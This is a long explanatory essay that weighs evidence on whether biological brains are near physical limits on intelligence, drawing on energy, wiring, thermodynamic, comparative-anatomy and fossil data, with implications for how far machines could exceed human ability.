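Because most of the brain grows after birth, the child's body has to supply the energy. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) examined whether this slows the growth of the rest of the body. According to Lingam (2022), in *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes*, their results tentatively support an inverse relation between brain development and body growth from birth to adulthood. If the relation is causal, a larger brain might require a longer childhood or more food, which would be difficult for a family of foragers but would not affect a machine.

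The energy for a larger brain could also come from other organs using less. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which says that human ancestors could support a larger brain because their guts, which also use a lot of energy, became smaller. If this were a general rule, mammals with large brains for their size should have small guts. Navarrete and colleagues (2011) tested this across mammals and did not find this pattern. They proposed a trade-off with body fat instead. The 2013 review mentioned above concluded that none of the three main hypotheses about how mammals meet the energy needs of large brains holds in every group.

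Large brains may still require a lot of energy despite these failures. A species can supply that energy by saving on muscle, fat or growth, or by eating more, so different species may make different trade-offs. The guppy experiments did find some disadvantages in animals bred for larger brains. Humans also seem to have increased their total energy use. Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured energy use in orangutans in 2010, and Dunsworth and colleagues cite the result as evidence that people use more energy each day than orangutans do, though they add that more data on apes are needed.

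How much brain could a forager feed? Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated this in 2012 by comparing the energy that primates need with the energy they can find in a day. Lingam gives the equations, in kilocalories per day, for an animal that weighs *M* kilograms, has *N* billion neurons and feeds for *H* hours:

- energy for the body = 70 × *M*^0.75
- energy for the brain = 6 × *N*
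- energy from food = 25.4 × *H* × *M*^0.526

A 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons needs about 1,690 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain. An hour of feeding brings in about 237 kilocalories, so the person would have to feed for 9.3 hours a day. Eight hours, which may be the most a primate can sustain, would support only about 34 billion neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that raw food had kept the brains of great apes small, and that *Homo erectus*, an early human species, may have needed cooking to get past the limit.

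The same equations show that a better diet could easily remove this limit. Food that provided 16 per cent more energy per hour would bring the feeding time down to eight hours. Cooking, meat or better ways of finding food might each have achieved that. The result is also very sensitive to the assumptions. Lingam finds that if the body were 1.3 degrees warmer, the eight-hour limit would rise from 34 billion neurons to 85 billion. The model plausibly explains why apes have smaller brains than people, but it can't be used to find the biological ceiling. People who can buy food could get the energy for another 86 billion neurons from about 130 grams of sugar a day.

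*A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* (Longman, Stock and Wells, 2017) reports another experiment, which tested whether brain and muscle compete over a few minutes. In it, 62 male student rowers at Cambridge rowed as hard as they could for three minutes, memorised words from a list of 75 for three minutes, and did both at once for three minutes. When they combined the tasks, their average power fell 12.6 per cent, from 390 watts to 340, and the number of words they recalled fell 9.7 per cent, from 29.1 to 26.3. Longman and colleagues suggest that the brain and muscles were competing for glucose and oxygen, and that the body gave priority to the brain. The difference between the two percentages was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

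Competition for energy is a poor explanation of the lost power. The rowers lost about 50 watts, more than twice what the whole brain uses, so a modest increase in the brain's supply could not account for it. Those who lost more power also tended to lose more words, whereas a simple transfer of fuel from muscles to brain might have produced the opposite pattern. Divided attention would explain both losses, since it is hard to read a list while rowing at full effort. Longman and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear. Even if brain and muscles did compete for energy during three minutes of extreme effort, we could infer little from that about how large a brain a species can support over a lifetime.

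### If the birth canal is not the limit

Caesarean birth and plentiful food have loosened both constraints in rich countries, but this does not yet show how brain size would evolve without them. Caesareans have been common for only a few generations, far too few for a helpful genetic variant to spread, and larger brains would spread only if people who had them raised more surviving children. Plentiful food can also make birth harder. Warrener and colleagues cite evidence that severe obesity nearly triples a mother's risk of having a baby over 4 kilograms. In one comparison, the baby's head was too big for the birth canal in 6 per cent of births of unusually large babies and 2.1 per cent of similar births of smaller babies.

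The argument for headroom needs a constraint that applies to bodies and not to machines, but that constraint need not be the birth canal. Energy is a better candidate because it affects the brain throughout life and a machine can be supplied with far more of it. An ordinary British wall socket can deliver about 3,000 watts, enough for 150 brains.

The argument would be weaker if brains stopped growing because a larger one would have thought little better, a possibility Yudkowsky considered. For example, the parts of a larger brain might have been too far apart to work together quickly, and a machine could face a similar problem as it grew. The evidence from childbirth and feeding can't rule this out, because it concerns the difficulty of giving birth to and feeding people with larger brains, not how much better they would think.

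## Physical calculations: signal speed, wiring, noise and heat

A larger brain needs longer wiring as well as more food. Neurons signal to one another along axons, thin fibres that carry electrical pulses, and this communication takes about 80 per cent of the energy used by the human cortex. Several researchers have calculated how changing one part of a brain affects delay, space, noise and energy. Their results are a better argument than the size of the birth canal for thinking that brains like ours are near a limit, although the limits for machines made of other materials are much further away.

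### Four ways to improve a brain

In a 2011 Scientific American article, Douglas Fox considered four changes that might make an animal more intelligent: more neurons, more connections, faster axons and smaller neurons. Each change also creates a new problem.

In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so doubling the mass of a rodent's brain adds only about 60 per cent more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Primates avoid most of this problem because their neurons are hardly larger in larger brains, and doubling brain mass roughly doubles the number of neurons. But signals still take longer to cross a larger brain because they have farther to travel.

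Connections take up space. The corpus callosum, a thick bundle of axons, connects the two halves of the brain. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, told Fox that if this bundle thickened enough to keep a larger brain equally well connected, with no extra delay, it would push the two halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear. Large brains instead group neurons with similar functions into modules and run few long connections between them.

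Those few connections seem to matter. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with more direct paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, reports a similar result from 2014. These are correlations, but they suggest that a brain can't save much space by cutting its long connections.

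Thicker axons carry pulses faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 per cent. At that rate, doubling the speed would take four times the width and energy, and 16 times the space, since an axon's cross-section grows with the square of its width. Myelin, a fatty insulation, lets axons carry fast signals with less energy. According to *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014), larger brains rely more on thick, myelinated axons, which save energy but take up more room. The fastest of these carry a signal across the cortex in one to five milliseconds.

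Smaller neurons would sit closer together, which would shorten every connection, but they would also be noisier. A neuron produces its pulses by opening ion channels, tiny protein valves in its membrane, and ordinary heat makes these valves open and close at random. A large neuron has so many channels that the errors average out. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one channel opening by accident can set off a false pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would make fewer errors, but the neuron would use more energy to open them.

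This is good evidence that evolution has improved one component about as far as it can. It is weaker evidence about the whole brain, because good components can still be badly arranged. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth thinks the arrangement may also be close to its best, because bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all use the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. But these are old abilities, and the similarity is little evidence about mathematics or language. Laughlin himself expects diminishing returns and doubts that there is any hard limit.

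### How large could a brain of this design grow?

Michel Hofman, of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, tried to calculate where those returns run out. He compared the brains of monkeys, apes and people. Grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local circuits, grows almost in proportion to the whole brain (as brain volume to the power 0.985). White matter, the long-distance wiring, grows faster (to the power 1.241). A brain twice as large therefore has about twice as much grey matter but 2.36 times as much white matter. White matter fills about a third of a human brain, and in Hofman's model it would fill about half of a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

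The wiring would grow even faster if every unit in the brain were connected to every other. Connecting 100 units this way takes 9,900 one-way connections, and connecting 200 takes 39,800. Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex connects to only about a thousand others, which is still enough for a signal to travel between any two modules in about two steps.

Hofman finds a limit by subtracting the model's predicted volume of the neocortex, both grey and white matter, from the volume of the whole brain. This leaves the cerebellum, the brain stem and other structures beneath the cortex. At first these grow along with the brain. But the white matter takes up an ever larger share, and eventually the neocortex grows by more than the whole brain does, so the other structures have to shrink. They peak at 366 cubic centimetres, when the brain reaches 3,575 cubic centimetres. In a brain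 of about 8,750 cubic centimetres, there would be no room for them. Hofman argues that brains larger than 3,575 cubic centimetres would be worse at integrating information, and he treats that size as the peak of processing power.

Hofman puts modern humans at "about two-third of that maximum", which refers to the volume of the structures outside the neocortex, not to intelligence. These structures occupy roughly 244 cubic centimetres, out of a largest predicted volume of 366. A human brain has 38 per cent of the total volume predicted at the peak. The model assumes that processing power peaks when the structures outside the neocortex reach their largest volume, and it uses no measurements of ability.

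Hofman also describes two other models, which put the best size somewhat lower. In 1984 John Prothero and John Sundsten studied the folds of the cortex. As a brain grows, its folds become narrower, leaving less room at the base for fibres to pass in and out. The total area of these openings is largest when the brain's volume is about 2,800 cubic centimetres. Peter Cochrane and colleagues (1995) modelled how processing depends on connections and signal speed. They placed the human brain 20 to 30 per cent below the optimum, at about half the ideal volume.

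If Cochrane's figures are right, doubling the brain's size would improve its processing by only 25 to 43 per cent. That fits the evolutionary account well, since an animal would have to feed twice as much brain tissue for that gain. Cochrane and colleagues also found that heat and energy supply alone would not stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size.

All of these results assume that the brain keeps the same kinds of cells in the same arrangement. Hofman accepts that new structures or greater specialisation could change the answer, and some birds pack their neurons much more densely than primates do. He still concludes that evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". But his own model peaks at more than two and a half times the present volume, which hardly supports "nearly". The models do make it likely that simply enlarging a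 human brain would bring modest gains, and eventually losses.

### The least heat a computation can release

A machine doesn't need axons or ion channels, so any limit on it has to come from more general physics. The best-known candidate is the minimum heat released by erasing information, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961 (reviewed in Bormashenko, 2025, *Landauer's Principle*). Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin).

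Erasing a bit releases heat because the bit can be in either of two states before it is erased but only one afterwards. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot fall, so the surroundings must make up for the loss by warming up. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

A common guess is that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Since the brain uses 20 watts, each operation would take 2 × 10^−14 joules, about seven million times the limit for one bit.

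The number of operations is very uncertain, partly because nobody knows which events in a brain should count as operations. Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating it, which he summarises in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, and found that all of them suffer from how little we know about the way brains process information. Figures in recent arguments range from 10^14 to about 6 × 10^18, and the result changes accordingly:

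| Operations per second | Joules per operation, at 20 watts | Multiple of the limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^−13 | 67 million |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^−14 | 7 million |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^−16 | 67,000 |
| 6 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^−18 | 1,100 |

An operation may also erase several bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* allows about ten for a simple calculation with 8-bit numbers, which would reduce the earlier figure of seven million to 700,000. It puts current chips at about 10^13 operations per joule and the limit at 3 × 10^19, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The common guess for the brain is 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is five times the figure for chips but still far below the limit.

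Even this comparison is loose, because the brain's "operations" are internal events at its synapses, the junctions between neurons, and nobody can use them to do arbitrary calculations. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* pointed out that a chip that performs a million multiplications a second delivers a million answers, while a person may need minutes to multiply two long decimals.

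### Is the gap avoidable?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He pointed to the thousands of ions that a neuron must pump in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. Jacob Cannell, an AI engineer, argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard for a working computer, and he criticized Yudkowsky's passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

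Cannell starts from the fact that heat can flip a switch by accident. A switch that uses only the minimum energy would be wrong about half the time. By his figures, cutting the error rate to about one in a hundred takes around five times that energy, and a highly reliable switch takes about 50 times.

Synapses raise the requirement much further because they do more than switch on and off. In Cannell's model, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength and represents the answer by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. This number varies randomly by about its square root, so distinguishing 256 levels (8-bit precision) takes roughly 100,000 particles. He estimates that the brain's synapses would need 0.1 to 1 watt in total. Wiring would need about as much again, since he assumes that a signal loses at least one bit's worth of energy in every nanometre of wire.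 The total is 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with his figure of about 10 watts for the brain's actual use.

DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that physics requires none of this extra energy. In principle, a machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, so even a very reliable erasure need only use the minimum. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using about 16 times the energy needed to erase one bit, whereas Cannell's analogue method needs roughly 300,000 times the energy of one erasure. There is no minimum energy for moving information, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

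Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which, like brains, lose all the energy they use for switching. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he described the brain as close to a frontier where improving one quality means giving up another. He compared it to a car, which can be an efficient vehicle even though it is far slower than light.

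Jacob Cannell's claim about wiring has problems even for conventional computers. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes argued that the voltage in a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises everywhere at practically the same time, so the signal is not copied from one nanometre to the next and nothing has to be erased along the way.

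Another commenter, spxtr, tested the claim on a commercial coaxial cable. If one watt enters a 100-metre length, 0.906 watts turn to heat, and the signal that emerges can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), whereas Cannell's lower bound was about 10. The example shows that the bound is not a law of physics, but it doesn't show that chip wiring can be that efficient, because such a thick cable would not fit on a chip.

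The debate was part of a contest with $150 prizes, and Byrnes and DaemonicSigil were among the winners. The organiser, who said he judged as a layman, had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view but ended up "much more skeptical".

Much of the disagreement was about which limit to use. The brain can use hundreds of thousands of times the thermodynamic minimum energy and still be hard to improve on with analogue synapses and lossy wires. Cannell's stronger point is that chip designers don't yet know how to avoid most of these losses, but that doesn't show that physics makes them unavoidable.

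The newest estimate puts the brain's energy efficiency close to the thermodynamic limit. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres. They concluded that a brain stores information in long repeating patterns of pulses and can perform up to 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second. They calculated that this much computing needs at least 2.37 watts and that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, which makes it 79 per cent efficient.

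Ma and Guo's result depends almost entirely on the number of operations. Their minimum of 2.37 watts corresponds to 128 erased bits per operation, the length of two standard high-precision numbers. With the common guess of 10^15 operations a second and the same 128 bits, the brain would be about 8,000 times above the limit. Their operation count also implies that each synapse performs around 15,000 operations a second, although a typical synapse receives a pulse about once a second or less. Ma and Guo call their minimum only a "rough reference", but they also treat the high efficiency as support for the model that produced it, which is circular.

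Two physicists who advised Carlsmith on his estimates thought such a result was unlikely. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Jared Kaplan thought that most of the brain's computation probably shows up as information passing between synapses, and that getting close to Landauer's limit requires a very different assumption. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel says the brain is very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit, and mentions that some biological systems use billions of molecules to send about five bits.

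### What an inefficient machine could still do

Suppose that Ma and Guo are right and no device can compute much more per joule than a brain. A machine could still compute far more in total, because it could use far more joules. Birds may use less energy per mile than jet planes, as one commenter told Cannell, but jets are faster and carry passengers. A machine has several advantages that don't depend on efficiency:

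| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | Megawatts |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 150 million metres a second in a wire |
| Switching rate | Up to about 1,000 pulses a second | About a billion cycles a second |
| Volume | About 1.35 litres | A building, or many buildings |
| Copying | Another person has to learn for years | An exact copy of everything learned |

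Electricity is cheap compared with skilled work. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* gave the example of a machine that matches a person but uses a thousand times as much power as the brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost two dollars an hour.

Fast signals make a large machine practical. If a signal and its reply had to fit within the ten-millisecond limit, a brain could be only about 60 centimetres across, while a machine could be 750 kilometres across. Machines could also copy information quickly. Cannell estimates that a brain stores about 10 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transmit in less than 15 minutes.

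Faster switching is hard to turn into faster thought. Cannell estimates that one 2021 graphics chip could do as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. A thousand chips could together hold one brain-sized network and would have enough computing capacity to run a thousand copies of it at human speed. Running one copy a thousand times faster would be much more difficult, because the chips would spend most of their time and energy moving data.

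Cannell also considers a machine built like a brain, with memory and computation in the same place. He calculates that at a billion cycles a second it would use about 10 megawatts, and that in a space the size of a skull it would be hotter than the surface of the sun. His temperature formula assumes that the machine loses heat only by radiation, but blood cools a brain, and engineers cool chips with air or liquid. Engineers could also spread the machine out. A signal would still cross a machine 100 metres wide in about 1/1,250 of the time the quickest axons take to carry one across ten centimetres of brain. The longer wires would use more power, but a data centre can supply a lot.

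The most popular reply to Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* was that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". Cannell was disputing the idea that an AI could improve its own efficiency a millionfold within days, and he doesn't deny that machines can surpass people. A limit on efficiency is relevant to how fast an AI could improve in that way, but much less relevant to how capable machines could become over decades.

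Energy could still be a practical barrier if machines were inefficient enough. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from present-day semiconductors would probably need orders of magnitude more power than an industrial country has. They assume that the machine would be orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain and would have to outdo a large population rather than one person. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common guess, the efficiency gap between brains and chips is only about a factor of five. On Ma and Guo's figures, it is a factor of hundreds of millions. This argument therefore also depends on how much the brain computes, which is uncertain.

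Lawrence (2026), in *Information and Intelligence*, asks whether promises of superintelligence resemble promises of perpetual motion, since acquiring, storing and processing information all have physical limits. The comparison is a valid objection to a machine that is supposed to improve forever without more energy or data. But Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, so a builder with more energy can erase more bits. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using only energy captured on Earth. Whether 100,000 times as much computing would produce a much better mind, or just many more minds of the same quality, depends on how well software can use it.

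## Comparisons with other animals and extinct humans

Models such as Hofman's calculate what would happen if a primate brain grew but kept its design. Birds, elephants and whales have brains of different designs, so comparing them with people helps show which limits apply to brains in general. Fossil skulls show how quickly brains grew as human ancestors evolved, and whether that growth had begun to slow.

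### Denser and thriftier neurons in birds

Some birds make tools and remember where they have hidden food, although their brains are smaller than a walnut. To find out how, Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of parrots and songbirds in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). They dissolved the brains in detergent, mixed the loose cell nuclei evenly and took samples to count. For the same brain mass, these birds had on average twice as many neurons as primates. A macaw's 20-gram brain has as many neurons as a squirrel monkey's 30-gram brain, according to Scientific American. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex.

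Bird neurons also seem to use less energy than mammalian neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that glucose use per neuron is nearly the same in six species of mammals, which might limit how many neurons a mammal can sustain. For *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) scanned the brains of awake and anaesthetised pigeons and found that each neuron used about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron. Bird neurons are smaller, but Kaya von Eugen says in *Bird neurons use three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022) that size alone does not explain so large a difference.

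In the feeding model of Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, a saving like that would cut the feeding time of a human forager living on raw food from 9.3 hours a day to 7.9, just within the eight-hour limit.

Human brain tissue is therefore not at the biological limit for either neuron density or energy use per neuron. Nobody knows whether a brain the size of ours could match the birds on both, but if it did, it would have about 170 billion neurons and use about two thirds as much energy as it does now. The Scientist's *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* reports at most 3.14 billion neurons for any parrot in the study, so birds provide no example of this design at anything like human size. A small neuron that uses little energy may also do less than a large one. *Bird brains* suggests that birds evolved dense brains because flight limits their weight. Mammals that walk would have had less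 to gain from packing neurons so tightly, which may be why they never did.

### Where elephants and whales keep their neurons

Several animals have larger brains than people, and some have more neurons. But mammals have most of their neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and fewer in the cortex, which does more of the planning and reasoning. The two need separate counts:

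| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 1.5 kg | 16 billion | 69 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.45 kg | 6 to 7 billion | – |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion | 251 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Pilot whale | About 3.6 kg | 37 billion, or about 3 billion | – |

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but that 97.5 per cent of them are in its cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think the extra neurons may control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

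The two estimates of pilot whales' neuron numbers come from different methods. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, counted about 200 neurons per animal in small samples from ten brains and scaled up to the whole neocortex, which gave 37.2 billion neurons, about twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, dissolved half of one minke whale's brain and found a quarter as many cortical neurons as an earlier team had estimated for that species by sampling. They predict about 3 billion for a pilot whale, based on the pattern in whales' hoofed relatives.

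Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher figures to too little sampling. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a random sample of 200 neurons has an error of only about 7 per cent. Uneven density can't explain the higher figures either, since even the densest piece of the minke whale's cortex had less than half the density that the earlier estimate implies. One of the methods probably has a systematic error. The lower count fits the pattern in dozens of other mammals, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the low figure for pilot whales is still a prediction.

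Counts of human neurons are uncertain too. The usual total of around 86 billion is based on four men's brains, and a later count of five women's brains averaged 67 billion (Goriely 2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*). Goriely concludes that the true average could be from 61 to 99 billion, while Lent (2025) defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Even the lowest is well above the elephant's 5.6 billion.

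If the lower whale figures are right, people have more cortical neurons than any other animal in the table. Within species, the evidence that more neurons mean more intelligence is mixed. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, researchers found this link in guppies bred for large and small brains but not in laboratory mice. In people there seems to be a moderate link, which differs between the sexes.

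### Did three lineages reach the same ceiling?

Jacob Cannell has argued that brains in three separate lineages (elephants, whales and human ancestors) grew to around 200 billion neurons and then stopped. A blue whale's brain is about 0.007 per cent of its body weight, so a much larger brain would barely increase the food it needs. He infers that more neurons would have brought little benefit. Signals might take too long to cross a larger brain, or a single body might not take in enough information to make use of one.

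Neuron counts do not show a common ceiling. The whole brain has about 57 billion neurons in the minke whale, 86 billion in people and 257 billion in the elephant, although people have the most in the cortex. The elephant's total is about 4.5 times the whale's, which is a wide range for lineages that have supposedly reached the same limit.

Another explanation is that in whales and their hoofed relatives, the number of cortical neurons grows only as brain mass to the power 0.6. By the formula Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use, a whale would need a brain of about 48 kilograms to have as many cortical neurons as a person. That brain would be roughly 45 centimetres across, so signals would take a long time to cross it. Whales may well have reached a point where a larger brain brings little benefit, but primates reach it much later because their neurons stay small.

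Whale brains may also have grown for reasons that have little to do with thinking. The minke whale's cortex and cerebellum are about as heavy as its body size would predict. Some researchers think whales needed large brains to stay warm, since an animal may lose heat 90 times faster in water than in air. All of a minke whale's cortical neurons contain a protein linked to producing heat, compared with about a third in its hoofed relatives.

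A larger brain may have disadvantages besides needing more food. An active brain uses oxygen, and *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* proposes that this may keep dolphins' dives shorter than those of deep-diving whales. A whale that filters krill and has no hands may also gain little from better planning. In Yudkowsky's terms, the fitness return on thinking could be small for a whale even if the cognitive return on a larger brain were large.

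Cannell rightly argues that scarce food can't explain why blue whales have such small brains for their size, so removing the energy constraint does not by itself produce better minds. He also suggests that the human brain is already too large for what it can learn in one lifetime. He compares it with artificial networks, which make the best use of computing power when their training data grow along with their size. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how to convert years of human experience into an amount of training data, even to within a factor of ten. If he is right, the limit comes from having one lifetime and one set of senses, so it would not apply to a machine that learns from millions of people's records.

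### Seven million years of skulls

The volume of a skull's interior is a good guide to the size of the brain it held. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give these averages:

| Group | Average volume (millilitres) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus*, about 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
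| *Homo erectus* | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* in the last ice ages | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* today | 1,330 | Over 500 |

Neanderthals had larger brains than people today, but so did the members of our own species who lived at the end of the ice ages. A human body can therefore grow and feed a larger brain than people have now. Tattersall and colleagues report that brain size increased independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, which suggests that larger brains were useful across a wide range of places and climates.

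Researchers disagree about whether brain size increased steadily. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds that brains grew from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change in between. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossils and allowed for body size. They conclude that brains grew gradually within each species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. Neither analysis suggests that growth was levelling off as brains approached their present size.

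Human brains seem to have shrunk over the past 10,000 years. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at about 10 per cent, or 100 to 150 millilitres, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that smaller bodies do not fully explain it. But in 2022 the anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed data that an earlier team had used to date the shrinkage to about 3,000 years ago, and found no decline. The result depends heavily on which skulls researchers compare, because only a few dozen from the ice ages are complete enough to measure.

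If brains did shrink, they did so while people were inventing farming, writing and cities. People may have needed less brain once they could rely on one another's knowledge, or farmers may have eaten worse than hunters. The smaller brains need not have had fewer neurons. Among the five women's brains that Goriely discusses, the lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to treat skull volume as a measure of ability.

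### Was intelligence getting harder to improve?

Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that intelligence did not become much harder to improve as it rose. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain had required exponentially more selection than the last, he reasons, the later step should have taken far longer. In a footnote, he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer analysis.

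He is right about the timing, since each step took roughly one and a half million years. Average brain volume rose by 513 millilitres in the first step and by 540 in the second, which ends with the people of the last ice ages. But proportional growth slowed. Brains more than doubled in the first step and grew by 56 per cent in the second. Whether returns diminished therefore depends partly on whether growth is measured in millilitres or as a proportion, and neither is a measure of intelligence.

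Time is also a poor measure of how much selection took place. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. If every change had been an increase, brains could have grown from *Homo erectus* size to ice-age *Homo sapiens* size, a difference of about four standard deviations, in around 30 generations. The growth took tens of thousands of generations, so increases and decreases must have almost cancelled out. The time it took therefore reflects how consistently selection favoured larger brains more than how hard brains were to improve.

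Selection could also have become stronger. Püschel and colleagues suggest that brains, culture and language may have driven one another's growth, which would explain why later species changed faster. Equal periods of time would then have involved different amounts of selection, so the returns to selection could have been diminishing all along.

To establish Yudkowsky's claim, researchers would need to know how strongly selection favoured thinking in each period, how much ability each species gained, and how much of that gain was genetic rather than learned. Ancient DNA may eventually help with Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*, but nobody has a genome from *Australopithecus*. Stone tools are the main evidence of early ability, but they are hard to interpret. Tattersall and colleagues note that small-brained australopiths were probably making them before 2.8 million years ago, and that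 their brains did not grow then or soon after.

The fossil evidence also has a selection bias. Only a species that became able to study its own past can ask this question, so it will always find that its ancestors' intelligence kept improving. At most, the fossils are evidence against the idea that the returns from larger brains had collapsed before brains reached human size. They can't show whether still larger brains would have brought further gains.

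### A gain that could happen only once

People have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and they have sent spacecraft out of the solar system. This suggests that a small improvement in a brain can greatly increase what it achieves, and that another small improvement might do the same. The main objection is that the gap in achievement may come mostly from language and accumulated culture. Once a species can pass on knowledge well enough for it to build up, its achievements can grow for thousands of years without any change in its brains. A species crosses that threshold only once, so another small improvement in the human brain might not bring a similar jump.

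A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose each generation discovers one new technique and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, the stock of techniques settles at 2. If it passes on 90 per cent, the stock settles at 10, and at 99 per cent it settles at 100. (For a share *r*, the stock settles at 1/(1 − *r*).) Better teaching that raises the share from 50 to 99 per cent therefore multiplies the stock by 50, although each generation is no more inventive. Doubling the number of discoveries per generation only doubles the stock.

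Much of human history fits this account. For most of our species' existence, people were foragers with brains at least as large as ours. Almost all the technology that separates us from them came after farming began. A child who grew up without other people would not learn to speak, let alone reinvent mathematics. Tattersall and colleagues think that modern thought began when people with large brains invented language, and that this departed from the long trend towards larger brains rather than being its final stage.

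But culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees don't acquire human culture even when people raise them. Researchers have brought up chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them signs, but none has learned to talk as a small child does. Human brains must be better at something to begin with, perhaps imitation, memory or grasping what a speaker means. Better brains made culture possible, and culture then multiplied what they could do. Because their effects multiply, it is hard to say how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is due to each.

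Yudkowsky's argument from the fossils is one reply. If evolution kept producing improvements between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens*, human intelligence was not a single lucky step. This is a fair point, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that larger brains brought large gains in ability before language existed.

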